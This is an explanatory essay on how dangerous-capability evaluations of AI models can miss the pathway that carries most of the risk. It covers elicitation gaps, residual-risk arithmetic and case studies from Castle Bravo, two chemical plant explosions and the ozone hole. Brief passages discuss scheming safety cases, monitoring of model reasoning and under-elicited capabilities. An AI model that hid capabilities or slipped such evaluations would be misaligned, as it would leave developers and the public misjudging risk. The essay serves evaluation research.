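# Omitted pathways in dangerous-capability evaluations

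## What is an omitted pathway, and when does it supply most of the risk?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help people do, something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks or making a biological weapon. A pathway is one complete way a system or process can produce the outcome of concern. An omitted pathway is one that the evaluators left out or tested too weakly to detect. Many omissions matter little, but an omission matters a great deal when the missing pathway is the dominant pathway, meaning the one that accounts for most of the probability or size of the outcome.

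### Who tests, and what rests on the result

AI developers test for a fairly short list of dangers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, covers chemical and biological weapons, the ability to do AI research, cyberattacks, and alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI's categories are similar. The system card that Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has sections on biological threats, cyber threats and AI self-improvement. Outside groups also test some models before release. The biosecurity group SecureBio found in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best performers refuse over 90%.

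Developers use dangerous-capability evaluations to decide on security, safeguards and release. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that, after internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities, a level defined in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A month later it released GPT-6 Astra and classified it at that level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists added protections, including stricter isolation during development, monitoring of the model's full record of work and reasoning, and an alignment evaluation that can block internal use.

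Developers also base decisions on negative findings. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 had reached its threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons but not the one for novel weapons, and it released the model with the biological safeguards it already used for earlier models. If the tests behind that judgement missed a pathway, the safeguards could be too weak, and the results would not show it. Outside reviewers sometimes interpret a developer's evidence differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with access to extensive non-public data, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

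### From a test score to a risk

*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, defines a dangerous capability as a model's ability to help an adversary advance along a path to misuse. It does not measure realized harm, which also depends on where the model runs, what the user wants and which filters screen the output. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, also separates capability from harm and concludes that capability evaluations cannot determine a system's absolute risk.

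To get from the score to the risk, an evaluator needs a threat model, which states who might cause harm, with what resources and by which steps. A threat model for a network attack might specify a small criminal group with a few thousand dollars and a public AI model, and the steps from finding a flaw to shutting down a hospital's computers. The evaluator may also want to know the uplift, which is how much more people achieve with an AI system than without it. If the group could have done as well with a search engine, the uplift is zero, however well the model scores.

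Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which does a lot of this work, lists techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Testers can prompt the model to split a task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, generate several answers and keep the best, or have several copies criticize each other. Much of this requires a scaffold (also called a harness), the software around a model that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. Testers also set a token budget, which limits how much text the model can read and write on a task.

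Changing any of these may change the score. The elicitation gap is the difference between performance measured in one setup and performance reachable in a better one. AISI points out that attackers vary widely in their skill at elicitation, their expertise and their access to computing resources, so whether a setup is too weak depends on the threat model. The same scaffold might roughly match what an amateur would use but be far weaker than what a state would use.

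### Unlisted, untested, weakly tested

An evaluator can lose a pathway in three ways.

An unlisted pathway is a route to harm that was never included in the threat model. Google DeepMind's safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) for using a model inside the company rested on the theory that severe harm would require the model to have both stealth and situational awareness, roughly a working knowledge of its own circumstances. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives the outside reviewers' own list of routes to severe harm, which includes one that seems to need neither ability: a model that is simply unreliable. A credible route of this kind weakens the theory even if it is improbable, but judging whether it supplies much of the risk would require an estimate of its probability.

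An untested pathway is one that evaluators have identified but not tested. For chemical and biological weapons, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that evaluations generally assess individual tools, while a real project might use several AI systems together from start to finish. This end-to-end pathway is known, but comprehensive studies of it are rare because they are expensive and face legal and ethical limits.

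A weakly tested pathway is one that evaluators listed and tested, but with a setup too poor to show that the model could use it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaw, and 71% after other researchers gave it a better scaffold. Someone who saw only the 5% result could not have told whether the model lacked the ability or the setup was poor.

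In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought it "extremely likely" that existing evaluations would miss important threat vectors or under-elicit the models. They argued from principle and a handful of cases, without counting misses, and developers have since changed their tests. Still, they treat evaluation results as lower bounds because a model that passes a test has the capability, but a model that fails may have it too.

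### Total risk and residual risk

One line of bookkeeping helps to keep these cases apart:

Total risk = risk through tested pathways + residual risk

Residual risk is the risk from pathways that the analysis either did not list or listed but did not test. Where pathways overlap, the residual should include only cases in which harm occurs and no tested pathway would have produced it; otherwise the total counts some harm twice. When a pathway is tested weakly, the error is in the tested part of the estimate, where the evaluator has entered too small a number. A published estimate can therefore be too low in both parts, and correcting one does not correct the other. For example, testing with better scaffolds does not account for the risk from a pathway that nobody thought of.

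*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a similar subtraction, defining uncharacterized capabilities as the set of relevant capabilities minus the set of assessed ones. The subtraction identifies what is missing but doesn't measure how much risk it carries. The paper notes that gaps in evaluation create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists.

Developers do give omitted pathways some space. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 followed eight numbered pathways to harm from misaligned models with a section headed "Other pathways". By August, the misalignment argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) included "Threat modeling is sufficient" as one of its eight numbered claims, which amounts to claiming that omitted pathways add little risk.

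*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that required a "compelling case" that no unevaluated threat model carries substantial risk. The assessors scored the policy at 25% for the precision of its method, partly because it did not explain how anyone would make that case. The risk from unevaluated threat models can be estimated, but this requires separate methods.

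### How pathways and steps combine

Whether an omission makes an estimate too low or too high depends on how the parts fit together.

Take first a harm that any one of several pathways can bring about. If the pathways are independent, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, harm fails to occur only when every one of them fails:

P(harm) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Each additional pathway multiplies the chance of avoiding harm by a number no greater than 1, so the total risk either rises or stays the same. Leaving a pathway out therefore understates the risk, unless that pathway was impossible anyway. OpenAI likewise counts a model's cyber capability as critical if the model meets either of two conditions. It can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human intervention, or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened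 targets from only a high-level goal. An evaluator who tested only one condition and got a negative result would not have shown that the model was below the threshold.

An intelligent adversary changes the sum. Someone who can make one attempt, and knows the odds, takes the best pathway available:

P(harm) = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

If attackers know each pathway's odds of success and choose the best one, the weaker pathways add nothing to the risk, and the estimate depends on whether the evaluator found the strongest. Omitting that pathway understates the risk, possibly by a lot. Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluators testing for misuse have to identify and deal with every threat vector a malicious actor could exploit, and have to be better than the attackers at finding them. Real attackers don't know the odds perfectly, so assuming they pick the strongest pathway gives a worst case.

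Steps within a single pathway behave the other way round. If an attack needs every one of its steps, the probabilities multiply, each taken on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded:

P(harm) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a path has three required steps and each succeeds 50% of the time, an evaluator would estimate a 12.5% chance of completing it. If the evaluator forgot a fourth required step that succeeds only 10% of the time, the true chance is 1.25%, and the estimate was ten times too high. *FUSE* sensibly divides its misuse path into three links and measures one link at a time, but anything else the path needs, such as a laboratory or a buyer, would lower the probability of harm further.

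In practice the structures nest, because there may be several ways to complete a required step. If the 10% step has an alternative that works half the time, independently of the original method, the chance of getting past that step rises to 55%, and the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises from 1.25% to about 6.9%. An evaluator would overstate the risk by forgetting the step, but understate it by including the step and missing the alternative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it is unclear whether tests of single tools under- or overestimate real danger. That seems right to the extent that such tests leave out both steps that might fail and combinations that might succeed.

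Probabilistic risk assessment is a standard engineering method for analyzing structures like these. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) applies it to AI by tracing causal chains forward from a model's capabilities to harm and backward from harm to its sources, then combining the scenarios into broader risk categories. The combining step is needed because separately reassuring results don't show how large the total risk is.

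### A worked example

Suppose evaluators have tested ten independent pathways to some disaster, any one of which would be enough, and estimated that each had a 0.5% chance of succeeding (the figures are invented). The chance that all ten fail is 0.995¹⁰, or about 95.1%, so the total risk from these pathways is about 4.9%.

Now add one pathway that nobody tested, with a probability of 20%. The chance that all eleven fail is 0.951 × 0.8, or about 76.1%, and the total rises to 23.9%. The residual risk was 19 percentage points, about four-fifths of the total. How much the omission matters depends on how the pathways combine, as the same eleven numbers show under other assumptions:

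| How the outcome comes about | Ten tested pathways | With the eleventh |
|---|---|---|
| Any pathway suffices, all independent | 4.9% | 23.9% |
| An adversary picks the best pathway | 0.5% | 20% |
| An attacker picks one pathway at random | 0.5% | 2.3% |

The adversary's row shows the largest increase, a factor of forty. An attacker who picks a pathway blindly gains much less from the eleventh, because he usually does not choose it.

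Independence is a strong assumption, but the example depends little on it. If any one pathway suffices, the total probability is at least the largest single probability and at most the sum of them all. The ten tested pathways therefore carry a combined risk of between 0.5% and 5%, however they are correlated, and adding the eleventh raises the total to between 20% and 25%. Even in the least favourable case, the omitted pathway accounts for three-quarters of the total.

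### Why the number of tests says little about coverage

The evaluators in the example covered ten of the eleven pathways, or 91%, but only about a fifth of the risk. To match the risk from the pathway they missed, they would have had to find and test another 45 pathways at 0.5% each. If the missed pathway had also been at 0.5%, including it would have raised the total from 4.9% to 5.4%, and 91% would have been a fair description of their coverage. The number of pathways tested is a good measure of coverage when each contributes roughly the same risk, but not when their contributions are very unequal.

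An omitted pathway can also supply most of the risk because it would cause far more harm than the others. If each of the ten pathways has a probability of 0.5% and would kill 100 people, together they contribute 5 expected deaths. An omitted pathway with a probability of only 0.1% that would kill a million people contributes 1,000, so the least likely pathway is the dominant one. People usually cite Castle Bravo, the 1954 hydrogen-bomb test that released far more energy than its designers predicted, as the physical example of this kind of omission.

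The number of tests can also mislead in a more ordinary way, because ten tests may all be versions of the same pathway. The evaluator has then measured that pathway carefully, but no others.

None of this makes it likely that a given omission is the one that supplies most of the risk. An evaluator who struck one of the eleven pathways off the list at random would hit the 20% one about 9% of the time, and a competent evaluator would hit it less often, because competent people put the most probable and most harmful routes at the top of the list. But expensive, legally awkward, many-part pathways tend to go untested, and being expensive to test doesn't make a pathway less likely to cause harm. Attackers also have good reason to look where defenders have not. Which tendency is stronger probably varies by field and can't be determined by arithmetic.

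### A two-part standard

Saying that a test missed the pathway that mattered makes two claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that the evaluators did not list the pathway, did not test it, or tested it in a setup that could not have shown it. A threat model, a task list and a description of the scaffold and token budget are usually enough to establish this. The second is that adding the pathway accounts for most of the outcome. Showing this requires either a recalculation, as in the step from 4.9% to 23.9%, or an ablation, which is a rerun with one component removed or added to measure how much that component contributes to the result.

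Every test leaves something out, so finding an omission after something terrible happens doesn't show that the omitted pathway was the cause, though people often assume it was. The eleventh pathway at 0.5%, for example, was also absent from the test, but it supplied only about a tenth of the total risk.

Ablation results can mislead. In a chain where every step is required, removing any one brings the result to zero, so the model, the scaffold and the internet connection would each appear to supply all of it. Such a rerun shows that the component was necessary. To measure how much it added, evaluators have to compare the full setup with the one they actually used. Where an adversary picks the best pathway, ablations can instead understate what a pathway contributes. If two routes each offer 20%, an attacker who loses one takes the other and the risk stays at 20%, so each route looks worthless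 when removed alone. The evaluator would have to remove both to find that together they supplied nearly all of the risk.

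## Did a missing lithium reaction cause the Castle Bravo surprise?

The United States tested the Castle Bravo bomb at Bikini Atoll, in the Marshall Islands, on 1 March 1954. The bomb had a yield of 15 megatons, the energy of 15 million tons of TNT. *Castle Bravo revisited* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives the maximum predicted yield as 6 megatons. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands more than a hundred miles downwind and a Japanese fishing crew. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, calls the test the greatest single radiological disaster in American history.

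The usual explanation is that the bomb's designers left a nuclear reaction out of their predictions. The fuel contained lithium, which has two natural forms, lithium-6 and lithium-7. Neutrons can turn either one into tritium, a heavy kind of hydrogen that fuses easily. In this account, the designers counted on the lithium-6 and treated the lithium-7 as inert, but the lithium-7 supplied the extra energy. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, FPRI (2015), the designers wrongly claimed that a certain lithium reaction would not be important.

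Estimates of the size of the surprise differ slightly. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, the designers predicted five to six megatons, so the actual yield was two and a half to three times the forecast. By Wellerstein's figures, the excess was at least 9 of the 15 megatons. If lithium-7 supplied all of that excess, it supplied at least 60% of the yield, and Castle Bravo would be a very clear example of an omitted dominant pathway.

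People who write about AI risk still tell it this way. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the companion site to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, credits the physicist Enrico Fermi with understanding his 1942 reactor before he started it. It then uses Castle Bravo to show that Fermi could still have been wrong, and explains the tripled yield by saying lithium-7 "was not actually inert". The philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book on threats to humanity's survival, *The Precipice*, uses the same story as evidence that careful calculations can fail.

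In a comment on *The Precipice* (2020), the Bayesian Investor blog's review of Ord's book of the same name, one reader argues that lithium-7 must have released about as much energy as lithium-6 because the bomb produced 2.5 times the expected energy. This argument is circular because it assumes that lithium-7 caused the whole excess, which is what the commenter was trying to show. Another commenter asked whether anyone understood in detail what was wrong with the old model, and whether a corrected model matched what happened. Four years later, two physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory whose scientists had made the forecast, published a partial answer.

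### What Los Alamos found in 2024

Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, mostly trace how physicists measured lithium's reactions with neutrons. A cross section is the likelihood that a neutron will cause a given reaction in a nucleus. Physicists had studied lithium-6 since the 1930s, but the lithium-7 reaction needs much faster neutrons, which few sources could produce. Serious interest in how both isotopes react with such fast neutrons began only in 1953.

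The first published observation of tritium from this lithium-7 reaction appeared, by coincidence, on the day of the test. It gave a cross section of 50 millibarns. Four months later, in July 1954, another Los Alamos physicist working mainly from existing data had arrived at 325 millibarns, more than six times as high. Part of the rise may reflect better accounting, since the first figure covered only one of the ways the reaction can produce tritium. An experiment later that year gave about 300 millibarns, and the modern value is 302.

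Bates and Chadwick also think physicists should have expected the tritium, because by 1954 they knew enough about how lithium-7 breaks up. The usual story is fairly accurate up to this point.

Bates and Chadwick call the lithium explanation false. Modern Los Alamos simulations show that the lithium-7 reactions "did not contribute very significantly" to Bravo's yield. This contradicted the laboratory's own internal documents as well as popular histories, which repeat what Bates and Chadwick call folklore, so they asked colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, another US weapons laboratory, to check. Peter Rambo ran Livermore's codes on the same problem and got similar results.

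A large error in one input can have only a small effect on the output. Suppose, with invented figures, that lithium-7 supplied 6% of the yield and the designers' value for it was six times too small, at 1%. Their forecast would have been about 5% low, whereas Bravo's actual forecast was at least 50% low.

The actual cause of the surprise is still unclear, and Bates and Chadwick write that it "may never be fully understood". They speculate that other parts of the calculation were deficient, perhaps the equations of state, which relate a material's pressure to its density and temperature. Weapons work was moving fast in the mid-1950s, and few documents explain how anyone resolved the discrepancy.

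### How much an outsider can check

The history of the measurements is fairly open. Bates and Chadwick cite the journal articles and numbered laboratory reports that contain the 1954 estimates and the later experimental results, and anyone can compare these values with modern nuclear data.

The paper gives no yield figures from its simulations and doesn't compare runs with and without lithium-7. It refers instead to a March 2024 Los Alamos report, *Li-7 Cross Sections and the Puzzle of the Castle Bravo Prediction*. That report is probably not public, because its number begins with LA-CP, and Los Alamos uses LA-UR for reports approved for unlimited release. Livermore checked the simulations with its own codes, which makes a programming error unlikely. But both laboratories worked on the same problem, so a mistake in their description of the bomb would presumably have affected both.

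So a reader has to take the central claim largely on trust, though there are decent reasons to do so. Bates and Chadwick are contradicting their own laboratory's account, and they sought a second opinion before publishing. The sources they list for the older story are internal documents and popular books, one of which quotes the physicist Harold Agnew. A recollection by someone close to the events is some evidence, but it can't establish how much energy came from each reaction.

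"Not very significantly" is vague, and a number would be better. Even so, the missing lithium reaction probably doesn't explain the surprise. If lithium-7 had supplied a tenth of the actual yield, or 1.5 megatons, adding that to the maximum forecast of 6 megatons would have given 7.5, only half the actual yield.

### The omission and the cause

The lithium story meets only the first half of the standard that calls for separate evidence of an omission and of its effect. The designers understood lithium-7 poorly and treated it crudely, but putting the reaction back does not account for the error.

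Even "omission" may be too strong a word. In the comments under Wellerstein's article, a reader quoted Lorna Arnold's history *Britain and the H-Bomb*, which says the designers ignored lithium-7, realised their mistake and sent a warning that arrived too late. Wellerstein doubted this. As he understood it, the designers were unsure how well lithium-7 would burn, and well before Bravo they were planning to test it. If he was right, lithium-7 was a weakly modelled pathway, which the designers had listed but underestimated.

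The lithium story concerns Bravo's yield, but people remember the test for its fallout, and the unexpectedly large explosion was only one cause of that. Wellerstein points out that about two-thirds of the energy came from fission, which produces the radioactive debris, and that the bomb went off at the surface of a coral reef. Coral breaks into pieces heavy enough to fall back quickly, while still dangerously radioactive. He judges that the radiological disaster was avoidable despite the uncertainty about yield and weather.

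The planners had already had a warning from the 1952 Mike test, which was also a large explosion on a coral reef and produced very similar contamination. But the fallout blew out over open sea, and monitoring seems to have taken place only on the islands, so many planners came to believe that Mike had produced very little fallout. This is a better example than lithium of inadequate testing concealing a dangerous pathway. Fallout undoubtedly caused the harm to the islanders, but it is harder to establish how much the false reassurance from Mike influenced the decisions about Bravo.

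### Ord's two calculations

Ord pairs Bravo with a more frightening calculation, about whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Invention and Technology's *What Edward Teller Did* recounts that J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a group of physicists at Berkeley in the summer of 1942, where they discussed whether an atomic bomb could ignite a fusion bomb. Edward Teller suggested that nitrogen nuclei in the air might also fuse and release enough energy to keep the reaction spreading. Teller recalled on Web of Stories that Arthur Compton, one of the project's senior physicists, treated the danger as a main argument for giving the group a separate place to work.

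The physicists concluded that it would not happen. *Book Review*, the Slate Star Codex blog's review of *The Precipice*, says they also ruled out a self-sustaining fusion reaction in lithium-7, a conclusion that Bravo later proved wrong. The review quotes Ord as saying of the two Berkeley calculations that "they got one right and one wrong".

The second half of that score is wrong. The usual account of Bravo concerns whether fast neutrons can break lithium-7 into tritium and helium, not whether lithium-7 can sustain a fusion reaction. If Bates and Chadwick are right, this breakup made little difference to the yield. The calculation that failed was the yield forecast for a particular bomb, made more than a decade after the Berkeley meeting. Ord could not have known about the new simulations, which came out four years after his book.

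The best-known written version of the ignition calculation dates from 1946, the year after the first atomic test, and may not match the wartime argument exactly. In it, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared how fast burning air would gain and lose energy.

When estimating the energy gain, they assumed the worst wherever they were unsure. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei would fuse far more readily than they expected, and that every fusion would release as much energy as the likely reactions allowed. The main energy loss came from electrons in the hot air, which give off radiation that escapes because air is transparent to it. Losses were at least about 1.6 times gains at every temperature they considered. The abstract, as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, adds that only bombs much larger than those then under consideration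 could produce such temperatures. A bomb would also have to heat a large enough volume of air, which one of their estimates put at a sphere more than 50 metres in radius. In a smaller volume, too much energy would escape for the reaction to sustain itself.

Ord's score doesn't reflect a difference between this calculation and a yield forecast. A yield forecast is meant to be accurate, and an error can push it either way. The ignition calculation was meant to overstate the danger, so most errors in its nitrogen figures would have left the real risk lower than the calculated one. That makes it less vulnerable to the kind of bad inputs that people blamed for Bravo. It gives less protection against a process that nobody included, as the three physicists acknowledged. They allowed for a distant possibility that the atmosphere could burn in some less simple way, and they wanted further work because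 the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

Participants and later writers disagree about how worrying this was. Hans Bethe, who was at the Berkeley meeting, told an interviewer in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute", as Nautilus reports, and he found unjustified assumptions in Teller's reasoning. *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project*, an essay that defends the physicists against Ord's criticism, quotes another interview in which Bethe agrees that he was completely certain by the time of the first test. It argues that failing to check would have been negligent, and that the physicists did check. By contrast, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) reports, from Ord's book, that many atomic scientists feared their calculations could be missing something. When James Conant, one of the project's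 administrators, saw the first test's unexpectedly bright flash, he briefly believed that the atmosphere had caught fire.

Bethe may well have been right to be certain about the physics, but Ord is concerned that an argument may contain a mistake its makers can't see, and their confidence is weak evidence that it doesn't. Bravo's designers were experts who cared a great deal about their problem, and the yield was still two and a half times their predicted maximum. This shows that an expert forecast in this field could fail badly, but one failure can't establish how often calculations go wrong, and it certainly doesn't give the ignition argument even odds of being mistaken.

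That point still holds after the correction. If anything, the failure is slightly more troubling, because the next team can add a known missing reaction to its model, while an error that nobody has identified in seventy years could be present in other calculations from the same period. Bravo's forecast did fail, but there is no longer good reason to attribute the failure to an omitted lithium reaction, so Bravo is not a documented case of a missing reaction supplying most of the energy.

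## How can a physical model or test leave out the reaction that matters most?

In two chemical plants and in the Antarctic stratosphere, a reaction that the designers or modellers had not allowed for did most of the damage. Investigators later reproduced each reaction in the laboratory. People also use Castle Bravo to illustrate this kind of omission, but it turned out to be a poor example.

Reaction rates respond differently to changes in conditions, so a reaction that is too slow to notice in the tested temperature range can be the fastest one when the vessel is a couple of hundred degrees hotter.

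### A worked example with two reactions

Chemists usually describe the effect of temperature with the Arrhenius rate law:

k = A e^(−E/RT)

Here k is the rate constant, which sets how fast a reaction runs for given amounts of its ingredients. T is the temperature in kelvin, and R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin. E is the activation energy, roughly the energy barrier molecules must cross to react, and A reflects how often they meet in a way that could make them react. The higher the activation energy, the more steeply the rate climbs with temperature.

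Suppose a mixture can undergo two reactions, with activation energies of 80 and 160 kilojoules per mole, and the second is 1,000 times slower at 450 K (about 350°F). The ratio of their rates is:

k₂/k₁ = (A₂/A₁) e^(−80,000/RT)

At 450 K the exponential is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so A₂/A₁ must be about 1.9 million to give a rate ratio of one in a thousand. The rates become equal near 665 K, where 80,000/RT equals the natural logarithm of 1.9 million, about 14.5. The table gives both rates as multiples of the first reaction's rate at 450 K.

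| Temperature | First reaction | Second reaction | Second reaction's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 K | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 500 K | 8.5 | 0.07 | 0.8% |
| 550 K | 49 | 2.4 | 5% |
| 600 K | 210 | 44 | 17% |
| 665 K | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 800 K | 11,600 | 134,000 | 92% |

A chemist who measured only up to 500 K could fit a one-reaction model that matched every measurement to within about 1%. At 800 K, the same model would underestimate the total rate by a factor of more than twelve. Repeating the tests below 500 K wouldn't help much unless the instruments could detect a discrepancy of less than 1%.

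If the second reaction releases more heat than the first each time it occurs, it becomes the larger source of heat before the two rates are equal, so equal rates are also a late warning. If it releases ten times as much, it already supplies half of the heat at about 574 K.

A reacting mixture that starts within the tested temperature range can heat itself beyond it. Cooling removes heat roughly in proportion to how much hotter the mixture is than the coolant, but the reactions produce heat at a rate that rises exponentially with temperature. Once the reactions produce heat faster than cooling removes it, the mixture gets hotter and the reactions speed up further, which engineers call a runaway reaction. Large vessels are more prone to this because they have less surface per litre through which to lose heat.

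### T2 Laboratories, 2007

T2 Laboratories was a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, that made a gasoline additive called MCMT. In the first step, operators heated sodium with an organic compound in a solvent called diglyme. On 19 December 2007, during the company's 175th batch, the reactor exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed four people, including one of the two owners, and injured 32.

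The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) found that the other owner, a chemist, had developed the process in about 110 test batches. The plant ran the first step at about 350°F, and he reported that no test batch went above 380°F. Above 390°F, sodium also reacts with the solvent, and his tests would have missed this second reaction, which is more energetic than the intended one.

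The test vessel held one litre and needed no cooling. The production reactor held 2,450 gallons (about 9,300 litres) and, assuming the same shape, had about 1/21 as much surface per litre. The difference showed in the first full-scale batch, which produced unexpected heat. The fifth had a runaway reaction, and the tenth also got hotter than the company expected. T2 changed the recipe after each of the first ten batches, which made it hard to isolate the problem. After the eleventh, it told investors that startup had been successful. At batch 42 it increased the batch size by a third, and the Board found no record of further analysis.

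On the day of the explosion, the operator reported a cooling problem at 1:23 pm, and the reactor burst ten minutes later. T2 cooled the reactor with city water. A single failure could interrupt the supply, and operators had no backup immediately available. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Finds T2 Laboratories Explosion Caused by Failure of Cooling System* (2009) gives a blocked water pipe or a failed valve as the likely fault.

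The Board's investigators found the second reaction in test cells that held only about 50 grams of the mixture. In cells open to a larger containment vessel, some of the liquid evaporated and cooled the rest. Two bursts of heat appeared, but the peak pressure stayed below 100 pounds per square inch. In sealed cells, the pressure from the same recipe passed 1,500 pounds per square inch, rising at a peak rate of about 32,000 pounds per square inch per minute, and burst the cell. Part of the difference arose because vapour had more space to spread into in the open tests. Even so, a company that had run only the open test could have found the second reaction and still badly underestimated it, much as an elicitation gap can lead evaluators to underestimate a model's capability.

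T2 missed other chances. A design consultant had told the company to carry out a formal hazard study, and the Board found no evidence that T2 did. The Board also cites a 1960 patent suggesting that sodium and diglyme react slightly above the normal operating temperature. The patent belonged to the group on which T2 based its process. This seems to conflict slightly with the Board's statement that its literature search found nothing published on the reactivity hazards of making MCMT. Perhaps the patent offered a clue but did not describe a hazard.

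The T2 case fits the standard for an omitted dominant pathway reasonably well. T2 hadn't tested the second reaction, between sodium and diglyme. When the investigators ran those two without the main organic ingredient, the mixture still reached about 1,600 pounds per square inch and burst the test cell. That result comes from one run, because the other attempt leaked, and the investigators did not run the intended reaction in a different solvent. Their tests therefore don't show exactly how much of the energy came from each reaction.

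They also calculated what emergency pressure relief could have done. T2's reactor had a rupture disk, a metal plate that breaks to let gas out, set at 400 pounds per square inch. The company had sized it for the hydrogen produced in normal operation. Once the second reaction began, a disk with that setting probably could not have saved the reactor, whatever its size. A disk set at 75 would probably have opened during the first reaction and let the liquid boil off, carrying away heat and ingredients before the second one could start.

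### Givaudan Sense Colour, 2024

At T2, testing missed a reaction that occurred just above the tested temperatures. But at Givaudan's caramel-colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, the dangerous reaction occurred at temperatures the operators used routinely. A reactor there exploded on 12 November 2024, killing two people and seriously injuring three.

*Fatal Batch Reactor Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour Facility* (2025), an interim update from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, describes a laboratory test of the batch's ingredients, which were sugar syrup, water, small amounts of acid and alkali, and an antifoam additive. The laboratory heated them in a closed vessel designed to keep the heat in, and the mixture released heat three times. The third and largest release began at 243°F, well below the 300°F set point for that stage of the batch. It raised the temperature by another 284°F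 and the pressure to 1,509 pounds per square inch, about twenty times what the reactor was built to withstand.

The laboratory then tested the syrup alone. It also had a runaway reaction, and after cooling it left gas at 419 pounds per square inch, compared with 490 for the full mixture in the same kind of test. The gas was mostly carbon dioxide from decomposing sugar. This ablation shows that the other ingredients were not necessary for a runaway, and it suggests that sugar supplied most of the gas. The ratio of the two pressures doesn't give sugar's exact share, since it also depends on how much sugar each sample contained.

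In normal operation, the reactor vented steam, which carried heat away and kept the decomposition slow. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's final report, *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026), concludes that the vent valve stuck shut 18 minutes before the explosion. Investigators could not determine why. Steam heating continued for about eight of those minutes, and when cooling water started, it could not remove heat fast enough. The emergency relief system opened as designed, and the pressure dipped, then climbed to at least 237 pounds per square inch in a vessel rated for 75.

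An overheated vessel had exploded at the same site in 2003, killing one worker, and in 2008 D.D. Williamson, which then owned the plant, hired consultants to lead a hazard study. The study listed several causes of high pressure in the reactors, including a blocked vent valve, the fault that started the 2024 accident. It did not list sugar decomposition, the reaction that made that fault so dangerous, and it counted the pressure relief system as a safeguard.

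The study also recommended testing the heat of reaction between two other ingredients, ammonia and ammonium bisulfite. In 2012 the company tested Product 034, which contained both ingredients and corn syrup. The mixture heated up sharply and produced gas. A consultant advised larger relief valves for the reactors that made Product 034, and the company enlarged the openings on Reactors 3 and 4 from 4.2 to 10.3 square inches. The company assumed that only this product could behave that way and did not find out which ingredient was responsible. The Board thinks further tests might have led the company to identify the sugar as the cause, which was also in most of its other products.

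In 2021 the plant added Reactor 5 and the reactor that later exploded, Reactor 6. It copied their relief system from Reactor 2, which still had the 4.2-square-inch opening. No document explained how anyone had chosen that size. The design team didn't know about the 2012 tests or the larger valves nearby, and the company decided a hazard analysis was unnecessary because the design was a copy.

Modelling for the Board found that a relief valve on Reactor 6 needed an opening of at least 16.7 square inches to meet the engineering code. That is four times the opening it had, and also larger than those of the valves on Reactors 3 and 4. Copying the better of the two existing designs might therefore not have been enough, though a valve somewhat below the code requirement might still have prevented the rupture. The modelling also found a cheaper solution, which was to remove the relief valve behind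 the 4-inch rupture disk already installed so that the disk could let out enough gas.

The evidence here is stronger than it is for Castle Bravo, because the investigators identified the missing reaction, reproduced it and calculated what difference it would have made to account for it. The accident required a stuck valve as well as sugar decomposition, but the plant had already listed a stuck valve as a fault, and relief systems exist to cope with faults like that.

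### The ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone in the stratosphere. A single chlorine atom can do this repeatedly:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step needs free oxygen atoms, which are plentiful about 40 kilometres up and scarce below about 25. Models based on reactions between gases therefore predicted that most of the loss would occur high in the stratosphere, where there is relatively little ozone. The US National Research Council's estimates of the eventual global loss fell from about 16.5% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984, as laboratories revised the reaction rates.

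In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published measurements from Halley Bay in Antarctica. The average total ozone overhead in October had fallen by a third, from about 300 Dobson units to about 200 in 1984. The forecast was for a loss of a few per cent.

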